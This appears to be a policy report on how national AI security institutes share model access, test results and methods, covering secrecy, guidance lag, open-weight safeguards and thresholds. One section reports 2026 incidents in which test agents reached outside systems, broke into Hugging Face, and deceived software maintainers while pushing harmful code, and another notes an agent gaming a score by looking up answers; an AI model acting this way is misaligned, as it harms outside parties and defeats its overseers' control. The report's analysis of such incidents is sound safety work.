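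A written agreement between London and Washington to cap the American head start, for example at two weeks, would address the security concern more directly. Nothing announced in October appears to include such a cap. When Bloomberg asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan replied that anyone who relies on another country's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that UK AISI should depend less on early access. They suggest it help build a market of certified private testers and do more research on identifying agents and tracing their actions.

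### What to publish and what to hold back

An agency that has tested a model must decide whom to tell. In a paper on ISED's website, Canada's institute argues for as much openness as possible by default. It says evaluators should at least state the purpose of the test, the method, the exact model and settings, the uncertainty in the results and any conflict of interest. The paper gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with a 95% interval of 74% to 89%, so a rival that scores 87 may be no better. Publishing that uncertainty would be very useful to a minister choosing between the two models and would not help an attacker.

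The Canadians would withhold three things. The first is test material that contains dangerous knowledge, such as questions and answers about making weapons. An evaluator can instead explain how it wrote and checked the questions, and perhaps add harmless invented examples. The second is the techniques that got past a model's safeguards. The third is a share of the test questions, even when they are harmless, so that later models cannot train on them. The size of this share is still disputed, but the paper concludes that only a large one would substantially reduce the problem.

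Keeping test questions secret protects the test but makes it harder to check, because a foreign agency that cannot read the questions has to trust a description of them. Evaluators may also need to keep the questions from the developer, which could otherwise train its next model to pass. *Position* (2025), a paper on outside tests of proprietary systems, argues that evaluators and developers both need privacy and that current arrangements protect the evaluator's secrets especially poorly.

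The Canadian approach to sensitive material varies the detail with the audience. The public gets enough to understand a result, trusted bodies such as the Network's members may get more under suitable controls, and the developer gets a full account of any weakness so that it can fix it. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share with an International Network*, sorted the material more strictly, by how much harm a leak would do and whether the institutes would lose developers' trust by sharing it.

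| What the British and American institutes should do | Material | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Share with the whole Network by default | Standards for testing and managing risk, testing software, definitions of an incident, lessons about running an institute | Little |
| Decide case by case | Detailed test methods, results after a model's release, early research, forecasts of what models will be able to do | Methods and forecasts could guide attackers; detailed results could upset the developer |
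| Keep from the Network for now, but perhaps share with a single trusted ally | Results before release, access to unreleased models, developers' secrets, detailed reports of break-ins at AI companies | Leaks to attackers or rival states; developers might stop cooperating |

The two schemes differ over techniques for getting past safeguards. The Canadians regard the Network's members as suitable recipients, whereas Thurnherr would weigh each case. Her last category raises a harder problem because it contains the results another agency needs most. A government that learns of a danger before release can still ask for changes or warn its hospitals. After release it may be too late, especially for an open-weight model. Thurnherr would withhold these results largely to protect developers' trust, which she accepts would matter less if institutes could compel disclosure. Part of the secrecy therefore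 exists because developers give access voluntarily. An institute could reduce the problem by telling its partners which ability worried it and which tests to run on the day of release, without sharing the model or the full results.

### When the threat itself is classified

Intelligence agencies hold some of the best evidence about who wants to use AI for an attack and where attackers get stuck, but most evaluators, including those at AI companies, cannot see it. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) proposes an American "AI Threat Fusion Center" to close this gap, starting with biological threats. Hersman used to direct the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon's body for countering weapons of mass destruction. At the centre, officials and company staff with security clearance would exchange intelligence, signs of misuse and findings about models. Companies would not have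 to hand over trade secrets or identifiable user records, and the government could not use what it received to punish the companies.

Officials would also write "tear lines", versions of a secret report that leave out enough detail to be shared more widely. Suppose an informant reveals that a certain gang can enter hospital networks but keeps setting off alarms once inside. Officials might write only that gangs of this kind usually fail after the first intrusion. A tester could then focus on whether a model helps an intruder avoid detection, without learning anything about the informant. But the tester could not judge how good the evidence was, and a single informant may be wrong.

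Hersman expects the number of people with clearance to stay small and limited to American citizens. Export laws may also forbid a company from sharing findings that could help someone build a weapon, and because the penalties are severe, its lawyers may decide it is safer not to share them. For work with allies, she recommends links between existing bodies, including CAISI and UK AISI, and possibly later the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Only four of the Network's ten members belong to the Five Eyes, so the other six would have to rely on tear lines (versions of classified reports edited for wider release) or on public evidence.

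The capability threshold for government review can also be secret. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 provides for developers to voluntarily give the US government a first look at models above a certain level of capability, but RUSI points out that this level is classified. Another country that isn't allowed to read the threshold can't copy it or disagree with it, and can't tell whether a model's absence from its own tests reflects the threshold or some other decision.

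### Does public guidance help attackers?

Some secrecy is necessary because spreading true information can cause harm or help someone cause it, a risk usually called an *information hazard*. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) sets out a procedure that RAND developed for its own biological research. Reviewers rate the probability and impact of misuse on a scale from one to five and place the work in one of four categories, from no risk to critical risk. Researchers can publish low-risk work in full, may have to leave methods or data out of riskier work, and in rare cases should stop the work. The procedure has not been peer-reviewed, and two reviewers could rate the same finding differently.

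The same reasoning helps answer the objection that public guidance on AI risks informs adversaries. Publishing a prompt that gets a particular model to ignore its safeguards is dangerous because anyone could copy it. Advice to run each test ten times is safe to publish, since an attacker who fails once would try again anyway. General elicitation methods fall between these two in risk. Thurnherr warns that methods for drawing out dangerous abilities could help attackers as well as evaluators, and that leaked results could point criminals and rival states towards promising lines of work.

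However, the people who most need guidance are often the least able to work it out alone. A hostile state can hire specialists and experiment with models for months, while a small agency or a hospital's software supplier may learn how to check a safeguard only if somebody publishes the method. Errors also last longer when methods are kept private. The institutes in the Network's first joint test would not have discovered that their scoring programs read the same answers differently if they had not shown one another their code.

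The objection therefore justifies withholding dangerous test material, and particular weaknesses at least until the developer has fixed them, but not how agencies count a success, choose an attacker to imitate or decide that a safeguard is good enough. There seems to be little direct evidence of how much attackers learn from such documents, so an agency unsure about a passage could reasonably share it with partners first and publish it later.

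### Two institutes of very different weight

The Network relies heavily on UK AISI and CAISI, but Transformer's comparison from the summer of 2026 shows that the two have become very unequal.

| | UK AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Almost six times as much as CAISI | About $15 million in 2026, a third of it from a loan |
| Staff | More than three times as many | A small team with a strong technical reputation |
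| Power over developers | None | None |
| Influence in government | Works with the NCSC; its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI | Little part in the main decisions about releases in 2026 |
| Published assessments | Continuing | Halted in June 2026 |

Administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, whose office later made the request about UK AISI, ordered CAISI to stop publishing. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, describes two explanations. Officially, CAISI was to pause its public assessments while the administration put the June executive order into effect. Some officials saw a struggle over who would control the testing, and complained that the executive order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI spoke up for CAISI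 in discussions with the administration. David Sacks, then a White House adviser on AI, worried more that overzealous testing by any agency would slow the release of models.

CAISI kept testing models internally and working on guidance, including the October practices for incidents with agents. In November the Associated Press found that CAISI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the* (2026). CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which critics saw as a threat to the staff's independence, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

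CAISI also had little say in what happened to the models it tested. Its staff seem to have examined Anthropic's models only days before the June export order, and its head reportedly received a briefing on what the models could do. But Transformer concludes that the order resulted from a contest among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, and that the technical findings had little effect on it. CAISI had only a marginal part in the government's decisions to delay GPT-5.6 and later approve it.

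Other agencies can read CAISI's methods but can no longer see how it applies them or compare its results with their own, even if its private work is excellent. If CAISI resumes publishing, they will have to ask whether the White House allowed every assessment to be released or only the convenient ones. The Canadian paper asks evaluators to declare their relationship with the developer. Declaring who in government can hold back or edit a report would be just as useful.

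A bill before Congress, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write CAISI's duties into law and raise its funding to $20 million. A more ambitious draft would provide $100 million. Both would make the centre harder to dismantle, but a president's advisers would still not have to follow its findings. Other members of the Network also need more staff and money. Canada is putting $50 million into expanding its institute, according to ISED's *Enhancing trust in artificial intelligence through increased transparency*. In July 2025 it also signed a $1 million partnership with UK AISI to research alignment (how to make AI systems do what people intend), according to the Government of Canada's *Question Period Note*.

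Agencies have different mandates, which more money will not change. UK AISI advises, while the EU's AI Office can fine companies. A developer may willingly show UK AISI a version of its model without safeguards, but object if the findings then reach the AI Office, which could use them as evidence. To share such findings, the two bodies would need to agree with developers beforehand on what the AI Office may do with them.

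### What the new names reveal about aims

The word "safety" has disappeared from the names of the British institute, the American centre and the Network itself. RUSI sees the British and American changes as part of a broader trend that scholars call *securitisation*, in which officials present a subject as so threatening that a small circle should decide it outside the usual public debate. The classified American threshold fits that description well, but the British name change fits it less well because UK AISI still publishes much of its work.

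An organisation's name is weak evidence of what it does, but the name can affect which harms it spends money and staff on. A security institute has less reason to study whether a model treats job applicants unfairly than whether it can write a computer virus. The Network chose the word "measurement", which suits members with different aims, since a government can want accurate measurements to regulate companies, defend its networks or sell more AI. "Super intelligence" mostly reflects the American president's preferred wording. These differences push joint work towards the harms that every member takes seriously, such as cyber attacks and weapons.

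The leaders disagree more openly about rules. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the United Nations in September that he wanted "a single set of global principles and standards" for the most advanced AI and would make this the main subject of Britain's G20 presidency, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. Trump dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme". Their governments still restored British access to the models three weeks later, so they can cooperate on testing while disagreeing about what the results should lead to.

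China's absence from the Network leaves a larger gap, because people everywhere use Chinese models. Alibaba's Qwen is the most downloaded model family on the website Hugging Face, and Singapore, a member of the Network, has built its national programme on it, as RUSI reports. An institute that finds a dangerous ability in a Chinese model has no Chinese counterparts at the Network's meetings. But members also have reasons for caution, and those that hesitate to share elicitation methods with one another are unlikely to share them with a strategic rival.

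On 25 September 2026, after a meeting between Trump and President Xi Jinping, the United States announced a separate line for communicating with China about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Chinese statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two governments planned to hold their next exchange by November, but it is unclear whether they did. The line could carry an urgent warning faster than the Network could. However, other countries would not see what the two governments tell each other, and the announcement does not appear to commit either side to common tests.

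Countries outside these two powers have begun to look for their own arrangement. In April 2026 Liz Kendall, then Britain's technology secretary, said that the United Kingdom would work on AI security with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). She added that many governments wanted to learn from UK AISI after it showed that Anthropic's Mythos could exploit security weaknesses. Oxford researchers have gone further and proposed that Britain, Canada, France, Japan and South Korea build advanced models together, in a project modelled on the CERN physics laboratory or the aircraft maker Airbus, according to Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access to* (2026).

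Pooling testers would help agencies sooner than building their own models. Five institutes that pool their testers can cover more languages and more kinds of attack than any could alone, and they can test open-weight models without anyone's permission. But they would still need American consent to examine an unreleased American model. RUSI notes that open models have come close to the leading closed ones on some hacking tests, although closed models still do best at the hardest work. A consortium with its own models would not depend on American consent, but building them would be expensive and take several years. Britain hosts about 4% of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control over only about 0.1%, according to the Oxford researchers.

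### Which obstacles could a common method ease?

Common methods could remove much of the difficulty caused by confusion or staff shortages. If agencies agreed on what every report must contain and which audience may see which details, officials would not have to negotiate each disclosure from scratch. Shared software lets a small institute run tests it could not have written itself. A standard format for tear lines could also include how confident the intelligence agency is without revealing its source, which would help testers who have only a sentence or two to rely on.

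A shared standard for secure testing might improve access a little. If UK AISI could show that its test environment, staff checks and handling of results met rules that American agencies had helped to write, the US government would have a weaker security case for delaying access. This would help only to the extent that security was the real reason for the delay.

Governments decide whether a developer must hand over a model, how far to trust allies with intelligence, whether China should see a test for weapons-related abilities, and whether a bad result should lead to regulation. The White House decides whether CAISI can publish. Methods and technical agreement cannot settle these questions, and a government can reverse its decisions within weeks, as Washington did in October.

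Harmonisation could also make one of these obstacles more damaging, because the more agencies rely on a single institute's tests, the more of them lose their evidence when that institute loses access. Thurnherr raises the related worry that institutes may end up sharing the same mistakes if they avoid all duplication. It therefore makes sense for at least two institutes, under different governments, to keep the ability to test the most dangerous models, even if much of their work overlaps.

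## Can common methods keep up with the technology, and how much should be fixed in common?

Even agencies with steady access to models may find that their agreed methods have fallen behind the models. The Network's members met in San Diego in December 2025 and published their guidance on automated tests in July 2026. Meanwhile, in April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had seen since it began testing. According to UK AISI, Mythos Preview improved most in simulated attacks with many steps. The July guidance does not cover this kind of test because it leaves out tests of agents.

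Tests can become too easy for new models faster than countries can write guidance. METR introduced a revised set of tasks in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). Its time horizons are reliable only if some of the tasks are long enough for the model to fail. By May, METR was warning in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that results above 16 hours were unreliable with these tasks, and an early version of Mythos Preview had already reached that limit. In June, the highest of METR's three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol was far above it.

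A test can also be faulty from the start. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI released in August 2024, after people had screened each one. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that at least 59.4% of these had marking programs that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Faulty marking lowers a score and leaked answers raise it, so nobody can tell from the score alone whether it is too high or too low. An OpenAI audit also found flaws in SWE-bench Pro, a newer and harder set.

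| Guidance or test | Start | End | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Network's guidance on automated tests | Meeting, December 2025 | Publication, July 2026 | About 7 months |
| The OPCW experts' findings on AI | Group announced, July 2024 | Publication, March 2026 | 20 months |
| NIST's guidance on misuse | First draft, July 2024 | Second draft, January 2025; no clear sign of a final version | 6 months between drafts |
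| METR's revised tasks | Release, January 2026 | Warning about results above 16 hours, May 2026 | Just over 3 months |
| SWE-bench Verified | Release, August 2024 | OpenAI's audit, February 2026 | 18 months |

This comparison is a little unfair to the people who write guidance, because advice on how to check a test should last for years, even though a named test, a pass mark or a fixed limit on a model's working time may last only months. An evaluator who followed the Network's advice on choosing a benchmark, for example, might have found the faults in SWE-bench Verified. A single government can also move faster than a group of ten countries. American agencies published their guidance on agent incidents three months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

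### Safeguards that stay with the provider

Faster drafting would not solve the problem that published models pose for some guidance. Once a company publishes a model's files, it permanently loses the safeguards that require it to run the model, such as monitoring and closing accounts. It can still train the model before release to refuse dangerous requests, but people with the files can often undo that training easily.

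This matters more as open-weight models improve. In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two leading Chinese open-weight models with closed models. The institute gave the models 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and simulated networks to attack. The attack on one of these networks has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours.

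GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed about as well on the short tasks as the best closed models released four months earlier. On the long attack, it matched a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks and did worse on the long attack. Open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had trailed by six to ten months. The safeguards built into the newer models hardly hindered the testers.

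UK AISI treats the evidence from the simulated networks as weaker because there were only a few, and none had defenders who might notice an intruder. It probably also slightly underestimated the open-weight models, since it did not try hard to bring out their full ability. The results cannot show whether open-weight models will match the jumps of April 2026.

If the gap stays at four to seven months, though, an ability that appeared in a closed model when the Network's members met in December could have been downloadable by the time they published in July. Agencies can use that time to get hospitals and other organisations to fix their software. Guidance that depends on a provider monitoring its users is less useful to them.

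The same applies to biological weapons. RAND (2026) recommends nine kinds of measures against attacks that use AI, and at least four would still work if the attacker ran a model privately. These include checking who buys the biological materials for a weapon, warning of outbreaks early and responding to them quickly. RAND also finds that several of the nine lose their effect if the United States acts alone.

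### How durable are safeguards for biological tools?

Developers of open-weight models have one safeguard that remains in the files after release. They can leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it and cannot easily reproduce it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reported that this worked well for text models, which resisted extensive attempts to retrain them and kept their other abilities. From this result, agencies could reasonably have expected filtering to protect specialised biological models too.

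In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues from UK AISI and elsewhere trained otherwise similar models with and without proteins from viruses. The filtered models were worse than the unfiltered models at tasks involving viral proteins and about as good at others, and the difference grew with model size. But someone with modest computing resources and the relevant data could restore nearly all of the lost performance through further training.

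Filtering may still stop someone who lacks the data or the skill to retrain a model. The researchers measured performance on standard scientific tasks, so their results do not show how much the models would help anyone make a weapon.

A developer can instead keep its tool private and let only approved people use it. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) recommended this in January, with stricter checks for riskier tools. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* also favours checking users' identities, since capable coding agents could help people undo filtering.

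However, managed access is weaker if someone can rebuild the tool from a published description. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving coding agents training data and either a paper about a tool or only its abstract. The best agents matched selected functions of the two simpler tools, including one whose code had never been public. None clearly rebuilt the most complex tool, though one scored highly on it by looking up known answers, which is another reason to inspect what an agent did before trusting its score.

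The agents may have remembered some published code from their training, and the researchers tested only a few functions. They also gave the agents the original training data, which a real developer might be able to keep private. Even so, a developer cannot assume that withholding code is enough to control a tool.

Filtering and managed access are still useful despite these two results. Filtering makes attackers work harder, and managed access lets a developer see how approved customers use the original tool. But NTI published its framework in January, nine months before this test of rebuilding, so an agency that turned its advice into a permanent rule would have missed a significant limitation. It would be safer to require developers to show how long a safeguard is likely to last, and to check again when agents improve.

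### When harm comes before release

Much guidance and law, including the EU code and the three American state laws, also treats release as the moment to check a model. The incidents of 2026 showed that a model can affect outsiders months before release, while its developer is still training or testing it.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had reached outside systems during tests, and attributed them to a faulty set-up at a third-party evaluator. Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models for several weeks and resumed them by the end of August, according to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*. By then it had built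 a monitor that blocks an agent's attempt to leave a test and alerts a person.

UK AISI had discovered its own incident two days before Anthropic's announcement. Its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test and stopped the agents within about an hour. UK AISI's *Incident Report* records 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code accepted into a public software project and deceived its maintainers, one of whom rejected the code. UK AISI found no evidence of lasting real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases human vigilance had been the only barrier.

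The agents had not broken out of their test environment. UK AISI had given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters. It had judged the risk of running without filters acceptable for older models and did not revisit that decision quickly enough. Some agents also received faulty instructions that made the task seem impossible by permitted means, but others misbehaved with correct instructions. UK AISI could not be sure how far the agents understood that they were affecting real people.

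UK AISI announced on 1 October, about two months after the incident, that it could resume most of its evaluation work. OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models on the same day, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. It had paused that training in September because an agent that was supposed to have no internet access had reached an outside chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI then had other agents attack its defences, and that they found weaknesses in almost every service that still had a limited internet connection.

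In November OpenAI described reviewing a model's safety before it moves from research to employee use, and again before public release. This suits the risk better than a single check at the end. To take the same approach, a national agency would need to know about a large training run or a dangerous test before it starts, and few current arrangements provide that information.

### What would countries gain from common methods?

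The main gain from common methods would be evidence that agencies can compare. Readers of UK AISI's findings on GLM-5.2 could also consult an assessment by CAISI, which judged the model's overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, an American model released six months earlier. (CAISI's assessment contains figures from 17 July, so the June halt to its publications evidently had exceptions.) The six-month gap falls within UK AISI's range of four to seven months. But UK AISI's figure covers only hacking and CAISI's covers overall ability, so the similar figures don't show that the institutes agree about either. With common tasks and reports, a minister in a third country could tell whether they do.

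Comparable results can still be wrong in the same way. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that a successful test proves a model can do at least that much, while a failed test proves much less, because better prompts or more attempts might have worked. Two agencies that use the same weak prompts will therefore get matching scores that are both too low. The best reply to this objection is that a common report would include the prompts and how much effort went into the test, so that a third agency could spot the weakness and try harder.

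Common methods could also save agencies from repeating one another's work. The saving in computing costs would be small, at least for automated tests. UK AISI estimated that one attempt at its 32-step network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5, or $850 for ten. Sharing is more worthwhile for the network itself, which experts have to build, and for trials like the one by Hong and colleagues, which kept 153 people busy for months. Fewer repeated tests would also mean fewer chances for an agent to escape its test environment. In the summer of 2026, UK AISI and CAISI jointly assessed the cyber abilities of the Chinese model Kimi K3 instead of publishing separate studies.

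However, repeating a test can reveal errors. The institutes in the Network's first joint test noticed their scoring errors only because their results differed. A second institute can get much of this benefit by checking a sample of the answers. If a scoring program marks one answer in 20 wrongly, an institute that marks 60 random answers by hand has about a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake.

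Small agencies probably have the most to gain from common methods. In June 2026 UK AISI published its *Engineering Playbook*, a guide to the computing systems behind its tests. It covers how to run untrusted code, keep records of every request to a model and host the largest open-weight models. Other governments already use AISI's free testing software, Inspect, which has a companion collection of more than 200 ready-made tests. Apollo Research, a group that evaluates AI models, gave up its own system after trying Inspect for three months.

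An agency that takes all its tools from others may also adopt their developers' priorities. The Atlantic Council warns that methods from a handful of countries do not always capture how AI performs in other societies, and that those societies have little influence over the standards. It recommends regional networks that develop their own expertise and contribute to a common baseline. Open software makes this possible because an agency can add local tasks without rebuilding the rest, though someone still has to pay for people who know how to write those tasks.

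### What could go wrong?

Agreeing on a method too early could make a mistake standard practice. In the Network's 2025 test of agents, raising the token limit above 2.5 million hardly improved the agents' results, so a committee might have made 2.5 million the standard. In 2026, UK AISI found that higher limits changed both the measured ability of agents and how fast the leading models appeared to improve. Agencies following the 2.5 million standard would have underestimated newer models.

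Frequent revision, the usual way to keep a standard current, makes it harder to compare new models with old ones. UK AISI handled this problem sensibly in its study of open-weight models. It used 70 older tasks to compare them with earlier results, then checked its conclusion on 96 tasks with a limit 20 times higher. The open-weight models still matched the same closed models most closely. Countries could likewise keep an old test to track trends and use a newer one to make decisions.

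Evaluators who share a method can miss the same problems. UK AISI noted that open internet access and disabled filters had been common practice in tests of advanced models, so the settings behind its own incident would probably have seemed normal to colleagues elsewhere. Common software carries a similar risk, because a scoring error in it would affect every agency that used it. Wide use helps with errors in the code, since more people look for them, and more than 240 people have contributed to Inspect. It helps less with an assumption that all the contributors make. At least one institute should therefore check important results with different software and tasks.

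Another objection is that countries that must all agree will settle for what the least willing member accepts. The Network's members left the interpretation of results out of their guidance, and each keeps its own discretion. But a common minimum does not stop anyone from doing more, and the EU code already requires more testing effort than the Network recommends. A developer could still present the minimum as proof of safety, so a common text should state what it does not cover.

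Developers could also shape common methods to suit themselves. They know the models best, decide who can test them early and send experts to the committees that write standards. A company would prefer tests that its models pass. But governments would lose useful expertise if they excluded developers. OpenAI, for example, found the faults in SWE-bench Verified, a test it had helped to create. Governments can use this expertise and limit the conflict of interest by publishing who proposed each change, having outsiders repeat audits like OpenAI's, and keeping decisions about acceptable risk for themselves.

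### How software security agreed on a score

Computer security offers a precedent. Before 2005, companies rated software flaws on their own scales, so one company might call a flaw "critical" while another called it "important". The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) replaced these scales with a score from 0 to 10. FIRST, an international association of security teams, maintains CVSS.

An analyst using version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System answers eight questions about a security flaw, such as whether an attacker can reach it over a network, whether the attacker needs an account and how much damage the attacker could do. A published formula turns the answers into a score. The analyst publishes the answers with the score in a short code, so a reader who disagrees with the score can see which answer they dispute.

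Suppose a flaw in a hospital's software lets an attacker take complete control of the program over the internet, without an account. The flaw scores 9.8 (critical) if the attacker needs no help from anyone at the hospital, and 8.8 (high) if a member of staff must first click on something. Two careful analysts could disagree about whether a routine click counts as help, and so put the same flaw in different categories.

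Such disagreements are common. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder and colleagues (2023) surveyed 196 CVSS users and found that they answered some of its questions inconsistently, even for widespread types of flaw. In a follow-up with 59 of them, 68% gave different severity ratings to flaws they had rated before. Most knew about CVSS's problems but still found it useful.

FIRST and its predecessors released a second version of the system in 2007, a third in 2015, a clarified version 3.1 in 2019 and a fourth in 2023. In version 3.1, FIRST stressed that the score measures how severe a flaw is, and that an organisation needs other information to judge its risk. In version 4.0, it dropped a confusing question about whether an attack spreads beyond the faulty program, and offered more precise answers to the question of whether an attack needs a user's help. It also introduced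 labels that show whether a score takes account of current threats and local conditions. The American national database of software flaws kept issuing scores under the 2007 version until 2022.

Governments and companies attached their own rules to the common score. In 2019 the US government gave its civilian agencies 15 days to repair flaws rated critical in systems exposed to the internet, and 30 days for those rated high, so the disagreement over a click could double the time allowed. The score had helped agencies sort thousands of flaws, but it could not show which ones criminals would choose. In 2021 CISA added a list of flaws that attackers were known to be using, with deadlines that did not depend on the score.

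AI agencies face a harder task than analysts of software flaws. A software flaw usually stays the same until someone repairs it, while a model's measured ability can rise when a tester finds a better prompt. Few people oppose repairing a flaw, but restricting a model may deprive doctors and researchers of a useful tool. Analysts of software flaws needed five versions of their method over 18 years and still disagree, so the Network's members should expect to revise their own methods often.

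### Reports, tests or thresholds?

Countries could agree on a common report format and nothing else. The code published with each CVSS score lets people find the source of a disagreement without forcing them to agree, which suggests how much a common format can achieve. For AI, the report would need the results for each task and the details of method that the Network already asks evaluators to record. After the events of 2026, it should also record whether the agents had internet access and whether any safeguard depends on the provider. A common format would ask little of governments and would remain useful as tests change. But a small agency would still have to interpret reports on different tests, and a developer that ran no serious test could still fill in the report correctly.

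Countries could use common tests but set their own thresholds for acting on the results. Suppose hospitals in one country repair serious software flaws within 10 days, while those in another take 90. A model that lets a criminal gang exploit a newly published flaw in 30 days is a much greater danger to the second country, so the two could accept the same test result and still respond differently.

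Common tests would need an expiry date. Members could agree that a test lapses after a year unless two institutes renew it, and sooner if an audit finds serious faults or the best models solve nearly all of it. Members would also have to keep some questions secret and pay people to write new ones. Common tests seem worth this effort for short hacking tasks, which software can mark reliably. They are premature for agents as long as automated grading so often differs from human grading, and for laboratory work, where even the largest trial left wide uncertainty.

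A strong argument for common thresholds is that a country's own threshold cannot protect it from a model released elsewhere. A country whose hospitals respond quickly might allow a developer to release a model's files, and people could then use the model against countries whose hospitals respond slowly. A common threshold would also stop developers from choosing the most permissive country for a release.

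So far, countries have mainly shared thresholds that are easy to measure. Three American states and South Korea all use a threshold of 10²⁶ training calculations. But the largest protein model that Maiwald and colleagues trained needed only about 6 × 10²¹, less than a ten-thousandth of that threshold, on the usual estimate of six calculations per parameter for each token of data. A limit based on computing power would miss such specialised models, even if every country applied it carefully.

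A threshold based on ability would be more relevant, but it would depend on a test that might stop being useful within months. Leaked questions could raise every model's score and lead governments to restrict harmless models, while faulty marking could lower the scores and lead them to clear dangerous ones. A common threshold for warning other countries would be easier to defend than one for banning a release. For example, members could agree to alert one another within two days when any model passes a shared hacking test, and leave each government to decide what to do. A false alarm would take up a few days of some officials' time, while a correct one could give hospitals several months to repair their software before a similar model is free to download.
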